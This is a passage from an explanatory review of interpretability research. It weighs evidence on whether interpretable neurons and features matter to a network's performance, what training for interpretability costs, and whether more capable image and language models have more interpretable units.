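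The paradox explains only part of the disagreement. Morcos and colleagues also analysed layers separately, and the negative correlation remained in the early layers of the CIFAR-10 networks. Those networks used batch normalisation, and Amjad and colleagues found a less clear relationship in networks with it. The two groups also used different kinds of network, so the sign of the correlation may depend on network design.

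Amjad and colleagues describe an experiment by Ukita that ranked filters by how selectively they responded to edges at a particular angle. In early layers, removing the orientation-selective filters damaged the network more than removing unselective ones. An edge detector is easy for people to describe but unlikely to respond mainly to one class. Ukita's result therefore supports the within-model claim for a kind of interpretability that class selectivity does not capture.

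The importance of selective units also changes during training. *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training* (Ranadive, Thakurdesai and colleagues, 2023) followed ResNet-50 as it learned to classify ImageNet. Selectivity rose sharply during the first pass through the data. It then fell over the next three to five passes in the early and middle layers, but stayed high in the last block of layers. Removing selective units from the early and middle layers generally did more damage at the start of training than later.

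But even at the start, removing random units from those layers did more damage than removing selective ones. The selective units mattered more only in the last block, which is unsurprising because the network classifies from that block's output. Ranadive and colleagues suggest that selective units elsewhere are left over from when the network relied on crude shortcuts. They may have been useful then, since suppressing selectivity from the outset made training less successful.

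### Neurons that track language

Experiments on language networks also gave mixed results. In *What Is One Grain of Sand in the Desert?* (2018), Dalvi, Durrani and colleagues trained a classifier to read linguistic properties from a network's activations and ranked neurons by their weight in the classifier. Amjad and colleagues report that removing the top-ranked neurons harmed the tagging of words by part of speech and by meaning more than removing the same share of low-ranked ones.

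This is partly to be expected, because the ranking picks out neurons that are useful for such tagging. The effect on the network's own task is more informative. Dalvi and colleagues also tested ablation on translation and text prediction, and according to Ranadive and colleagues, removing the selective neurons did more harm.

The best-known interpretable neuron in a language network mattered less than it seemed to. OpenAI's *Unsupervised sentiment neuron* describes a network of 4,096 units trained to predict the next character in 82 million Amazon reviews. The researchers then trained a classifier to tell positive reviews from negative ones using the units' activations. The classifier used surprisingly few units, and one of them appeared to track sentiment by itself.

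Donnelly and Roegiest (2019), in *On Interpretability and Feature Representations*, found that removing the sentiment neuron barely affected such a classifier and could even improve it. A classifier that used 100 random neurons did better than one that used the sentiment neuron, so information about sentiment was evidently available in many parts of the network. However, both results concern a classifier that researchers added afterwards, so they don't show how much the network itself needed the neuron to predict the next character.

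### Why removing a unit can mislead

When several units carry the same information, removing them one at a time can make each look unimportant. Suppose a network has to distinguish dogs from cats, which are equally common. It has two units, and both have an activation of 1 for dogs and 0 for cats. The network answers "dog" whenever the two activations add up to more than 0.5. Removing one unit leaves the sum for a dog at 1, so every answer is still correct. Removing both makes the network always answer "cat", which is correct half the time.

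Amjad and colleagues describe the opposite case, in which two units are useful only in combination. Each is active for half of the dog images and half of the cat images. The image shows a dog if exactly one unit is active and a cat if both or neither are. The table compares the two networks when ablation sets units to zero.

| Network | Selectivity of each unit | Accuracy intact | One unit removed | Both removed |
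|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two copies | 1 | 100% | 100% | 50% |
| Two units that work only together | 0 | 100% | 50% | 50% |

Removing these four units one at a time would show a perfect negative correlation between selectivity and importance. Yet the first network can't recognise a dog without both its selective units. Each network depends entirely on its two units, and the networks differ only in how much those units duplicate each other.

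Real networks contain duplication of this kind. In one layer of the CIFAR-10 networks that Amjad and colleagues trained, about 100 of the most informative neurons were enough for full performance, but the researchers had to remove about 250 to destroy the network's ability to classify. Cumulative ablation helps with this problem, but it can't separate a unit's contribution from that of the others removed with it.

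Later layers may also compensate for a missing part, an effect researchers call self-repair. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) compared two measures of a layer's importance in a 7-billion-parameter language model as it completed factual statements. The layer's direct effect is what it adds to the logit (score) of the model's preferred next token while everything else stays fixed. Its total effect is the change in that logit when the researchers replace the layer's output with its output on another prompt and let the later layers respond.

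The total effect of removing a layer was often smaller than the layer's direct effect, even though later layers also lose an input they may need. When the researchers removed an attention layer, which moves information between tokens, a later attention layer sometimes contributed more. Other late layers, which normally lower the logit of the preferred token, lowered it less. In the middle of the model, these two responses together restored about 70% of the lost logit. A layer that directly adds 1.0 to the logit would then seem to add only 0.3 when judged by its removal.

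*Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (Rushing and Nanda, 2024) found that several families of models, running on ordinary text, showed self-repair after the removal of a single attention head, one of the parts that make up an attention layer. The amount of repair varied greatly from token to token, and sometimes the model did better without a head that had been helping. Possibly 30% of the repair came from normalisation, which divides the activations by their overall size. Removing a head often reduces that size, so everything that remains counts for more.

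McGrath and colleagues apply their warning to the experiments by Morcos and colleagues, arguing that a small total effect doesn't show that a component is unimportant. They add that a network is more likely to withstand the ablation of its more important components. If interpretable units are among the important ones, self-repair could hide their importance. But neither study of self-repair compared interpretable components with uninterpretable ones. Self-repair might reduce the measured importance of both kinds equally, which would leave their ranking unchanged.

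The measured damage also depends on the value that replaces a unit's activation. If a unit's activation always lies between 4.8 and 5.2, setting it to zero could wreck the output, although the unit carries little information, while setting it to its mean of 5 would change almost nothing. If a unit is instead at 10 on one image in ten and at zero on the rest, its mean is 1, a value it never takes, so zero is the more natural replacement. This may be why Morcos and colleagues found that setting units in their CIFAR-10 networks to their mean activations did more damage than setting them to zero. Amjad and colleagues found the opposite in a few cases, though the difference was slight. With either method, some of the damage may come from giving later layers activations they never normally receive, rather than from the loss of information.

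### Which parts matter in large language models

Researchers can avoid some of these problems by first finding the parts that matter and then asking what they represent. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, did this for subject–verb agreement in the language model Llama 3.1 8B. In "The athlete that the managers like", for example, the next verb has to agree with "athlete". They estimated each neuron's effect on the difference between the logits of the correct and incorrect verb forms, and selected the neurons with the largest estimated effects.

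Two tests then checked the selection on new sentences. The first set every other neuron in the comparison to its mean activity, to see whether the model could still choose the right form. The second did this to only the selected neurons, to see whether the model lost the ability. A selection of about 200 neurons nearly passed both tests. Because the second test removes all the selected neurons together, it can show that they matter as a group even if some of them duplicate others.

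Arora and colleagues needed about as many components with SAE features as with neurons. This result depended on measuring the neurons before a further multiplication by weights mixed them together. When they used the same layers' outputs after that multiplication, they needed about 100 times as many components.

In another task, the model had to name the capital of the state that contains a given city. Small groups of neurons represented intermediate steps, such as getting from the city to its state, and changing the neurons' activity changed the answer. Some neurons that matter are therefore interpretable, at least as groups. But the researchers chose neurons by their effect, so the results do not show whether uninterpretable neurons matter less on average.

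Choosing features by their activity instead can pick out the wrong ones. *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (Guo, Li and Chen, 2026) gives an example in which a model completed the prompt "In Turkey, people commonly speak" with "Turkish" with a probability of 0.349. A standard method ranked SAE features by how their activity related to the model's output. Removing the top-ranked feature barely changed the probability, while removing the 23rd raised it to 0.403, even though removing the 23rd changed the activations much less. The researchers chose this example after seeing their results, so it doesn't show how common the problem is.

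The effect of a small change depends on its size and on the output's sensitivity to it:

effect ≈ average over prompts of (change in activations × slope of the output)

For instance, removing a feature with a strength of 10 where the slope is 0.001 lowers the output by about 0.01. Removing one with a strength of 2 where the slope is 0.05 lowers it by about 0.1, so the weaker feature has ten times the effect. Across four pairs of models and SAEs, predictions from slopes got the direction of the change right for 91 to 97% of the single-feature ablations that had any effect. Predictions from the statistical relationship between activity and output were right for only 17 to 35%. One weakness of these statistical predictions is that they used a feature's activity only at the last token, so they predicted no change for features that were active only earlier.

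Guo and colleagues also prove that activity and output on ordinary prompts don't in general determine the effect of an intervention. Two models could behave identically on every activation pattern those prompts produce and still respond differently when an ablation creates a new pattern. Description scores come from activity on ordinary text, so they have the same limit.

A feature's effect may also be short-lived. Each layer of a language model adds its output to a running total that later layers read. Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) found in *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* that in five of seven model families, many layers partly cancelled what the previous layer had added. The cosine similarity between neighbouring layers' outputs averaged about −0.2, so if the two outputs were equally large, the second would cancel about a fifth of the first. The pattern was absent before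 training, and when the researchers changed the strength of one layer's output, the next layer's correction changed too. They suggest that each layer adds candidate features and the next layer removes the unsuitable ones. An SAE might then find an interpretable feature that the next layer removes.

Single SAE features often have small effects in image models as well. In *Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), suppressing one of eight selected features throughout an image lowered the logit of the correct class by 0.098 on average, while suppressing a random feature had no measurable effect. The evidence for a class was spread over many features and parts of the image. The random features are a weak comparison, because most SAE features are inactive on any given image and removing an inactive feature changes nothing. A fair test of the within-model claim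 would compare interpretable features with equally active, uninterpretable ones in the same layer.

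## What happens to performance when a network is trained to be interpretable?

Ablation shows how a trained network performs without a unit it learned to use, but it can't show whether the network had to learn such a unit or would have performed better with more of them. To test the intervention claim, researchers have to change interpretability during training and measure the effect on performance.

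### Raising and lowering class selectivity

Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Selectivity Considered Harmful*, did this for class selectivity. They added it to the loss, the quantity that training minimises:

loss = −Σ y_c log ŷ_c − α × (mean selectivity)

The sum is the usual classification loss, where y_c is 1 if c is the correct class and 0 otherwise, and ŷ_c is the probability that the network gives to class c. The mean selectivity is averaged over the units in each layer and then over all layers except the output layer, which has to be selective. A positive α rewards selectivity and a negative α penalises it. With α = −1, a mean selectivity of 0.35 adds 0.35 to the loss.

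The researchers trained 20 networks at each setting. They tested ResNet18, an 18-layer image classifier, on Tiny ImageNet, a collection of small photographs in 200 classes. It normally had a mean selectivity of 0.35 and labelled 51.6% of test images correctly. With α = −1, selectivity fell to 0.22 and accuracy rose to 53.6%. Lower selectivity did not improve the accuracy of two other networks, trained on CIFAR-10, but did little to reduce it.

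| Network | Cut in mean selectivity | Change in accuracy (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet18 | 1.6-fold | +2 |
| ResNet18 | 3-fold | none |
| ResNet20 | 2.5-fold | none |
| ResNet20 | about 20-fold, to nearly zero | about −2 |
| VGG16 | 5-fold | −0.5 |
| VGG16 | 10-fold | about −1 |

Raising selectivity made all three networks less accurate. In ResNet18, even the weakest reward for selectivity lowered accuracy, and the strongest reduced it to about 25%. In ResNet20, the reward also left many units dead, meaning they no longer responded to any image. Leavitt and Morcos replaced the ReLU with a version that lets through a small fraction of each negative value. This eliminated the dead units, but accuracy still fell sharply.

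A network could avoid the penalty without losing any information about classes, by rotating class-specific directions away from the axes of single units.

Leavitt and Morcos checked in two ways whether the penalty had only moved selectivity to other directions. First, they compared networks using a similarity measure that ignores rotations and other reversible linear changes. Penalised networks were less similar to normal networks than to each other, which would not have happened if the penalty had only rotated the directions. Second, they searched each layer for the set of perpendicular directions with the highest selectivity. The highest selectivity they could find fell as the penalty grew, so the network had not moved all its selectivity to other directions.

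Some selectivity may have remained despite the penalty. The most selective directions the search found were always more selective than the individual units, and in the last two convolutional layers their selectivity hardly depended on the penalty. The search was also limited to as many directions as a layer has units, all at right angles to each other, so it could have missed class-specific features in superposition.

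Changing selectivity can also slow training. ResNet-18 normally took 35 passes through the data to reach 95% of its best accuracy, but some versions with a moderate penalty or reward for selectivity took about 51. Ranadive and colleagues found that suppressing selectivity from the start made training the larger ResNet-50 less successful, so the gain on Tiny ImageNet may not carry over to larger classifiers.

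These experiments are strong evidence against trying to improve image classifiers by making their units more class-selective, but weaker evidence about interpretability. Units that people can easily describe, such as animal detectors, can have low class selectivity, so a penalised network could keep many of them. The extra term may also change the network in other ways, and the accuracies are for clean images, not corrupted ones.

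### Language models with few connections

Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, tried to make a network's connections easier to follow. They trained transformers, the standard architecture for language models, to predict Python code while forcing nearly all the weights to be zero. The layers of a transformer add their outputs to a running total, which is a list of numbers. A neuron in an ordinary transformer can use every number in that list, but one with few nonzero weights can use only a few, which makes training less likely to spread one concept over many places.

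After each training step, the researchers kept the largest weights in each matrix and set the rest to zero. They gradually reduced the number of weights they kept, usually over the first half of training. In the sparsest models, about 1 weight in 1,000 was nonzero. They also limited nonzero activations to about a quarter of the total at each place in the model.

They measured interpretability by how small a part of the model could perform a simple task. Each of their 20 tasks was a choice between two ways to continue a piece of code. In one, the model had to close a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. In another, it had to remember whether a variable held a set or a string.

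Gao and colleagues looked for the part of the network responsible for each task, which they called a circuit. They gave every neuron and other small component an on/off switch, and components that were off stayed at their mean activity. An optimisation procedure then set the switches to keep both the task loss and the number of active components low. The target loss was 0.15, which corresponds to giving the correct token a probability of about 86%. They measured interpretability by the number of connections in the resulting circuit, averaged over the tasks.

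A sparse model's circuits were about 16 times smaller than those of an ordinary, dense model that predicted code about equally well. Removing each circuit while leaving the rest of the model intact severely reduced performance on the circuit's task, so the circuit was necessary for the task as well as sufficient.

Training a network to be interpretable can make it perform worse than an ordinary model of the same size, or require more computation for equal performance. Both happened with the sparse models. When Gao and colleagues kept the total number of weights fixed and set more of them to zero, circuits became smaller but predictions became worse. When they made the model wider and kept the number of nonzero weights fixed, circuits became smaller and predictions improved. A large enough sparse model can therefore match the performance of a smaller dense one.

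Sparse networks, in which most weights are zero, take 100 to 1,000 times as much compute as comparable dense networks, both to train and to run. This is partly because their nonzero weights are scattered through each matrix, which makes poor use of the fastest units on AI chips. The widely used H100 performs about 989 trillion operations per second in the units that multiply dense blocks of numbers, but only about 60 trillion elsewhere.

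Gao and colleagues think sparse models of this kind are unlikely ever to become as efficient as dense ones. They also had difficulty keeping circuits interpretable as models grew beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025) proposes either extracting sparse circuits from existing dense models or finding more efficient ways to train for interpretability.

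In a first attempt at extraction, the researchers trained a sparse model together with layers that translated between its activations and those of a dense model. They then changed the part of the sparse model that represented the type of quotation mark and translated the change into the dense model. The dense model became much more likely to close a double-quoted string with a single quote. A similar experiment with colons and line breaks had a weaker effect.

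### A circuit that counts brackets

One of the 20 tasks was to close a Python list with "]" if it was a simple list, or with "]]" if it was a list inside another list. Gao and colleagues worked out the circuit by hand:

1. Each opening bracket activates a few channels that detect such brackets.
2. An attention head gives nearly equal weight to every earlier token and averages the detectors' activity. The model uses this average as its measure of nesting depth.
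3. A second attention head acts as a threshold. If the average is high enough, it makes "]]" more likely.

This method should fail when a list is long. Suppose the threshold is 0.15. Two opening brackets among ten tokens give an average of 0.2, so the model correctly outputs "]]". Two among forty tokens give only 0.05, so it wrongly outputs "]". The full model did make this error on long nested lists, and so did dense models of similar ability. The circuit should also fail when there are unmatched brackets before the list, because they raise the average. With such brackets in a comment, the model closed a simple list with "]]".

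Predicting errors on new kinds of input is a much harder test than predicting when a feature is active. This test supports the account of how the model handles brackets, but not of everything those components do. The main components of the circuit have 283 connections to the rest of the model. The researchers left another 59 components, with 1,217 more connections, out of their simplified account. They hand-picked circuits that looked simple, and each took about a day to interpret.

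### Whether the small circuits are faithful

Drori replicated the work in 2026 with models trained on simple English stories and argued that the circuits can be unfaithful. The sparse models again had smaller circuits than a dense one on two of three tasks, with mixed results on the third. Drori then invented a nonsense task, in which the correct next word was "is" after a man's name and "when" after a woman's. Pruning still found a circuit that was right more than 95% of the time, though it used about 30 components, compared with about 10 for choosing "he" or "she". Learning the nonsense rule would not have helped the model in training, so pruning had probably assembled the circuit from components that normally do other things.

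Another test used sentences like "When Leo sang, Mia thanked him", in which the pronoun has to match the first name. Every sentence used for pruning had one male and one female name, so a circuit could succeed either by matching the first name's gender or by using the opposite of the second's. Only the first method works when both names have the same gender. On such sentences, the full model gave the correct pronoun an average probability of 0.81, but many of the circuits gave it a probability near zero because they had reproduced the model's answers on the pruning sentences by a different method.

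Drori criticizes how researchers extract circuits, not the training of models with few weights, and the criticism doesn't apply equally to all of the original results. Drori set the switched-off components to zero, whereas Gao and colleagues set them to their means. In the replication, using means usually gave larger but possibly more faithful circuits. The bracket circuit also correctly predicted errors in a full model. The 16-fold difference in circuit size, however, depends on automatic pruning. Gao and colleagues pruned dense models in the same way, but the ratio would still be misleading if unfaithful shortcuts are easier to find in sparse models.

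Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, removed one weight at a time instead of searching for circuits. They recorded where in a text each removal changed the model's predictions most. A language model then wrote short rules, as small programs, for when the weight matters. One weight, for instance, mattered at the words "import" and "from".

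To test a rule, the researchers removed the weight everywhere except where the rule applied, and then everywhere except where it did not apply. Let D be the increase in loss from removing the weight completely, and let D₁ and D₂ be the increases in these two tests. The rule's score is:

score = the smaller of (1 − D₁/D) and D₂/D

If D is 0.0010, D₁ is 0.0001 and D₂ is 0.0009, the score is 0.9, which means the weight matters almost only where the rule applies. A weight passed if its best rule scored at least 0.75 and applied to no more than half of the text. The strictest test required a reliably high average over ten new samples of text.

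| Model | Weights that passed on the text used to write the rule | On new text | On ten new samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues' sparse model | 37.3% | 35.3% | 15.0% |
| Drori's sparse model | 21.4% | 17.2% | 9.6% |
| Drori's dense model | 13.2% | 9.0% | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70M (dense) | 12.0% | 5.0% | 0.4% |

Drori's two models are the best comparison because they have the same architecture and training text. The percentages count only nonzero weights, so zeros do not inflate the results for sparse models. Using a different language model to write the rules changed the percentages by up to 30 points but not the order of the models.

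Most of the sparse models' nonzero weights still failed the strictest test. The rules specify when a weight matters but not what it computes, and they usually just list a few tokens. Features tied to particular tokens also occur in untrained language models, so a comparison with an untrained sparse model would help show how much of this interpretability comes from learning. But rules limited to nearby tokens can't describe a weight that depends on the meaning of a whole sentence, so the method may also miss interpretable weights.

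### Changing what neurons compute

An earlier attempt to build a more interpretable language model changed only the function that its neurons apply. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Softmax Linear Units*, replaced the standard function, which resembles a ReLU, with:

SoLU(x) = x × softmax(x)

Here x is the list of numbers entering a layer's neurons. The softmax gives each number a positive share, with much larger shares for larger numbers, and the shares add up to 1. Multiplying each number by its share leaves (4, 0, 0, 0) almost the same but shrinks (1, 1, 1, 1) to (¼, ¼, ¼, ¼). A feature carried by one neuron therefore passes through nearly intact, while a feature spread over several neurons becomes weaker.

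With this change alone, neurons seemed much easier to interpret, but the models performed like ordinary ones that were 30 to 50% smaller. The loss was greater in larger models. One would expect this if superposition helps a model predict text. Elhage and colleagues then added a normalisation step after the new function. With this step, models of up to 50 billion parameters performed like ordinary ones 0.95 to 1.05 times their size, and training was less than 1% slower.

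Evaluators spent a minute or two on each neuron without knowing which model it came from, and counted a neuron as interpretable if one rule explained at least 80% of its strongest activations. In models with up to 40 layers, the share of interpretable neurons rose from about 35% to about 60%. In the largest model, with 64 layers, it rose only from 33% to 42%. The evaluators saw just 60 neurons from each version, so the increase in the largest model is about five neurons and could easily be due to chance.

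The normalisation step may have restored performance by bringing back superposition. It rescales a layer's activations according to their overall size, so features that the new function has shrunk can become large again. The evaluators inspected the neurons before this step, when such features were still small and easy to miss. One researcher examined a neuron that seemed to respond to "left" and "right" and found that its weaker activations were much more often unrelated to these words after normalisation.

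Elhage and colleagues later added that they had become more pessimistic about judging neurons by their strongest activations. A model trained to make those activations easy to interpret may still have neurons that are polysemantic when they activate more weakly. The apparent lack of any loss in performance may therefore be partly due to judging interpretability by the strongest activations.

### Many neurons, few of them active

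A layer can also become more interpretable if it has more neurons but activates only a few at a time, which reduces the need for superposition. *Mixture of Experts Made Intrinsically Interpretable* (Yang, Venhoff and colleagues, 2025) uses a mixture of experts, which splits a layer into several smaller networks and uses only some of them for each token. Developers normally choose this design to save compute. In the paper's version, MoE-X, each expert uses a ReLU, and each token goes to the experts predicted to have the fewest active neurons.

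They first trained models to predict the text of chess games, because the state of the board provides an objective list of properties a neuron could represent. Coverage measures how well the best single neuron identifies each property, averaged over the properties. Reconstruction measures how much of the board can be recovered from the neurons together. Both scores range from 0 to 1. The models in the table used the same number of parameters per token. Switch is a standard mixture of experts.

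| Model | Coverage | Reconstruction | Loss (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MoE-X | 0.428 | 0.840 | 0.211 |
| Switch | 0.424 | 0.734 | 0.212 |
| Ordinary transformer | 0.356 | 0.608 | 0.213 |
| Transformer with SoLU | 0.306 | 0.343 | 0.216 |

MoE-X had the most interpretable neurons and lost no accuracy, but nearly all of its gain in coverage came from the standard design. SoLU did worse than the ordinary transformer on both measures of interpretability. Its earlier advantage may not extend to chess or to tests that don't depend on strong activations.

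Although the models used the same number of parameters per token, the mixtures of experts stored four times as many neurons as the ordinary transformer, because they had eight experts and used two at a time. MoE-X also started from the weights of a trained dense model, which had required additional compute to train.

In the tests on ordinary language, even the number of active parameters differed. The small MoE-X used 180 million per token, while the GPT-2 model it outperformed used 124 million. Switch, another mixture of experts, is a fairer comparison. On a collection of web text, the small MoE-X had a perplexity of 19.4 and Switch had 18.4 (perplexity measures prediction error, so lower is better). At the medium size, MoE-X did better on this text, with 14.8 against 15.4, but the results on three other collections were mixed. MoE-X was therefore slightly less accurate than Switch at the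 small size and not clearly worse at the medium size.

On a detection test, the small MoE-X's neurons were about as interpretable as the features of an SAE trained on GPT-2, and the medium MoE-X's neurons were more interpretable. Replacing a model's real activations with an SAE's approximation reduces the model's accuracy. For the small GPT-2, this raised perplexity from 22.8 to 31.6.

### Building in concepts

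Some developers build a dictionary of features into the model. *Scaling Interpretable Transformers with Parity Bottleneck Layers* (2026) trained a model on the scale of GPT-2 using a fixed rule instead of a learned dictionary, which saves memory. It reports a "modest interpretability tax".

The largest attempt, described in Guide Labs' *Steerling-8B* (2026), is an 8-billion-parameter model with a component that represents concepts people can understand. Users can suppress or amplify these concepts without retraining the model. The company trained it on 1.35 trillion tokens and reports performance within range of models trained on two to seven times as much data. This comparison does not isolate the effect of interpretability on performance, since the models can also differ in architecture and data quality.

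*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) provides a more direct comparison. Guide Labs trained two kinds of language model, each with and without the concept component, over a thousandfold range of compute. Adding the component slightly shifted the exponents that describe how a model improves with compute, by a fixed amount for each kind of model. All four of the company's interpretability measures improved with scale.

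If an interpretable model has a different scaling exponent from an ordinary one, the percentage of extra compute it needs can change with scale. Suppose the part of the loss that training can remove falls in proportion to C⁻ᵃ, where C is compute, and that a is 0.050 for ordinary models and 0.049 for interpretable ones. If the two start with the same compute and loss and the ordinary model's compute grows 1,000-fold, the interpretable one's must grow by a factor of 1,000^(0.050/0.049), or about 1,150, to reach the same loss, which is 15% more compute. After a millionfold increase, it needs 33% more. If the interpretable model had the larger exponent, it would need less compute than the ordinary one.

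Guide Labs used its smaller models to predict the loss of Steerling-8B and came within 0.11 nats, the usual unit for a language model's loss. A margin that wide could hide a substantial drop in performance at full size. In Elhage and colleagues' experiments, a difference of only 0.01 nats was roughly equivalent to changing a model's size by 5%. Comparing Steerling-8B with an ordinary 8-billion-parameter model trained on the same data would give a much more precise estimate of any drop.

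## Do more capable models have more interpretable features?

Developers train most models for performance alone. The between-model claim is about whether the more capable of these models have more features that people can understand.

The best-known prediction comes from Chris Olah, who led interpretability research at OpenAI in 2019. That year, Evan Hubinger's *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety* described a curve that Olah had drawn, and Olah commented that the description was pretty accurate.

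### Olah's curve

The curve plots interpretability against a model's strength. It starts high because very simple models are easy to read. In linear regression, for example, each input has a single coefficient that shows how much that input adds to the answer. Interpretability then falls. Olah's explanation is that somewhat stronger models lack the capacity to represent the concepts they need, so they rely on confused substitutes. Even stronger models can represent the real concepts, and interpretability rises until models perform about as well as people. It then falls again as models find concepts that are well defined but unfamiliar to people.

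If this is right, closer study should make units easier to understand in the second low stretch but not in the first, where a unit responds to a jumble of things. In the comments on Hubinger's post, Olah wrote that he expected the concepts in the second stretch to be extremely useful to anyone who learned them, but to take more and more effort to understand.

Olah later listed the observations behind the curve in a discussion called *Is the "Valley of Confused Abstractions" real?*. A handwritten-digit classifier with no hidden layer is easy to understand, and one with a single hidden layer is very hard. Large convolutional networks for small images are perhaps slightly easier. AlexNet, an early ImageNet classifier, is noticeably more interpretable, and GoogLeNet, which is more accurate, is more interpretable still. He said that none of this was rigorous, that he had drawn the curve for a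 talk in about 2017, and that people shouldn't take it too seriously.

He also suggested that weak models might be hard to interpret because they overfit easy datasets or have more superposition, or that the trend might exist only in image models. Neel Nanda, another interpretability researcher, objected that language models don't fit the trend. He said that tiny image models are very hard to interpret, but one-layer transformers are easier to interpret than large ones.

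Daniel Filan, reviewing Hubinger's post, questioned the evidence for the part of the curve where interpretability rises with capability. Units in better classifiers seem to respond to human-like concepts, but he thought it hard to be confident of this without knowing how the network computes them. He added that a system can use concepts that are easy to understand and still be hard to interpret, as human brains are for neuroscientists.

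### Comparing image classifiers

In an early systematic comparison in 2017, Bau and colleagues used a method called Network Dissection to count how many different human-labelled concepts matched at least one unit in a late layer of each network. ResNet had the most, followed by VGG, GoogLeNet and AlexNet, which is roughly the order of their accuracy on ImageNet.

This fits the rising part of the curve, but a count favours networks with many units. AlexNet's last convolutional layer has 256 channels, while the matching layer of a large ResNet has 2,048. If a quarter of AlexNet's channels and a tenth of ResNet's each matched a different concept, ResNet would have about 205 interpretable units to AlexNet's 64, despite the smaller share.

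*Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel, 2023) instead compared the average unit across nine networks. These ranged from GoogLeNet, with 6.8 million parameters, to ConvNeXt-B, with 89 million. Some were trained on about a million images and others on 400 million. More than 1,900 people gave over 130,000 answers about 767 units in the two-choice test.

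People chose correctly about 80% of the time for all nine networks when the examples were real images. Most of the differences between networks were not statistically significant, even though their accuracy on ImageNet ranged from about 60% to 85%. None was more interpretable than GoogLeNet, which was almost ten years old, and the newest designs did slightly worse. Networks whose decisions were more like people's were no more interpretable. When the examples were generated images, interpretability seemed to fall as accuracy rose.

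The 80% applies only to the images that activate a unit most and least. For two of the networks, the researchers also tried slightly less extreme images, such as those at the 99th percentile of a unit's activations. People did much worse on these, and the units they understood best with the most extreme images were not reliably the ones they understood best with the less extreme ones. The small differences between networks might therefore change with more ordinary images.

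Nine networks are also too few to reveal a moderate relationship. In 2024, Zimmermann and colleagues used their automatic score to compare 835 classifiers, which had more than 70 million units in total, and found that more accurate classifiers had lower average scores. The correlation is −0.5 in the paper's text and −0.54 in a graph, so accuracy accounts for 25 to 29% of the variation in the averages. GoogLeNet again scored highest, although Network Dissection had ranked it third out of four.

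The averages ranged only from about 0.80 to 0.91. The most interpretable units scored about 0.95 in nearly every network, so most of the difference between networks came from the least interpretable units. In the networks with the widest spread, scores formed two groups, one only a little above the 0.5 expected from guessing. Suppose interpretable units average 0.92 and uninterpretable ones 0.55. A network with 10% uninterpretable units would average 0.88, and one with 30% would average 0.81. More accurate networks might have more uninterpretable units, while their other units are as interpretable as those in less accurate networks.

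Network design may also explain some of the differences. Units in convolutional layers scored higher than those in normalisation layers, so a network's average depends on its mix of layers. Wider layers tended to score higher than narrow ones in the same network, as expected if extra units reduce superposition. Accuracy leaves more than 70% of the variation unexplained, so equally accurate networks can differ considerably in interpretability. In an extreme case, Kumar and colleagues' two skull-drawing networks had almost the same output but very different internals.

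Superposition might also explain the negative correlation, if more accurate networks store more features in each unit. SAE features should then score higher for interpretability than units. In an exploratory test, Zimmermann and colleagues found no systematic difference between one layer's units and the features of two kinds of SAE, but a test of one layer is not enough to rule the explanation out.

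The decline could also be the second fall in Olah's curve, since some of the 835 classifiers may already label ImageNet photographs better than people do. The two-choice test can't confirm this because it can't distinguish a unit that tracks a precise but unfamiliar pattern from one that responds to a jumble of unrelated patterns. Both would score near 0.5, because the images that strongly activate either unit wouldn't look alike to a person.

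### One network during training

Zimmermann and colleagues also followed a ResNet-50 through 100 passes over ImageNet. Its average score was above chance at the start, rose to about 0.93 after the first pass, and then declined for the rest of training while accuracy improved. Nearly all of the initial rise came from the later layers.

They suggest that the network first learns simple detectors, for colours and basic shapes, because these improve its guesses fastest. For instance, a photograph with blue in it is more likely to show a fish. More complex detectors then replace these easily understood ones, which improves accuracy but makes the units harder to interpret. The images that activated units whose scores had dropped sharply between the second pass and the last were consistent with this explanation. Class selectivity followed a similar course in the early and middle layers of the ResNet-50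 that Ranadive and colleagues studied.

The decline resembles the first fall in Olah's curve but can't have the same cause. He attributed that fall to a lack of capacity, and a ResNet-50 has the same number of units throughout training. Interpretability also didn't rise later, although the network became far more accurate than it was after one pass.

### Neurons in language models

The first large comparison of language models gave a similar result to the one for image classifiers. OpenAI's *Language models can explain neurons in language models* (2023) used GPT-4 to describe every neuron in GPT-2 and scored each description by simulation. Just over 1,000 of the 307,200 neurons had descriptions that scored at least 0.8. *Automated Interpretability* (Atkinson and Feucht, 2024) notes that scores fell sharply as the model being explained grew. OpenAI suggested that this was possibly because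 later layers are harder to explain.

The result is now mainly of historical interest. First, the scores depended on the model that wrote the descriptions. Better models wrote better descriptions, GPT-4 did worse than people, and current models are far more capable than GPT-4. Second, neurons may have been the wrong thing to describe. The researchers also searched one layer for directions that were easy to explain, adjusting each direction to raise its score. These directions averaged 0.718, and the layer's neurons averaged 0.147. High scores are expected from a search that selects for them, but the result still shows that the layer had readable directions that were not among its neurons. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* later found that SAE features scored much higher than neurons in Llama 3.1 8B, a model about five times the size of the GPT-2 model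 that OpenAI studied.

Later comparisons of neurons have produced conflicting results about the effect of size. *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025), a survey, calls the question unsettled. It cites a study by Wang and colleagues in which making neurons less monosemantic improved performance, and one by Yan and colleagues in which monosemanticity increased with a model's capacity.

*Learning Towards Emergence* (2025) reports that neurons become less monosemantic as models grow. The researchers picked 1,000 random neurons from each size of model and found the feature each neuron was most specific to, from three collections of features that included natural languages and programming languages. They then compared the neuron's scores on inputs with that feature to its scores on all inputs, using the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic. This is the largest gap between two cumulative distributions, and ranges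 from 0 if they are identical to 1 if they don't overlap. The gap shrank as models grew, for all three collections.

A neuron could score as less monosemantic on this test only because it is more specialised. Suppose a neuron in a small model responds to all French text, while one in a large model responds only to French legal text, which makes up a tenth of the French passages. The second neuron is as inactive on the other nine tenths as it is on English, so the gap between French passages and all passages could be no more than about 0.1, even though the neuron responds to one clear concept.

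### More interpretable neurons, but a smaller share

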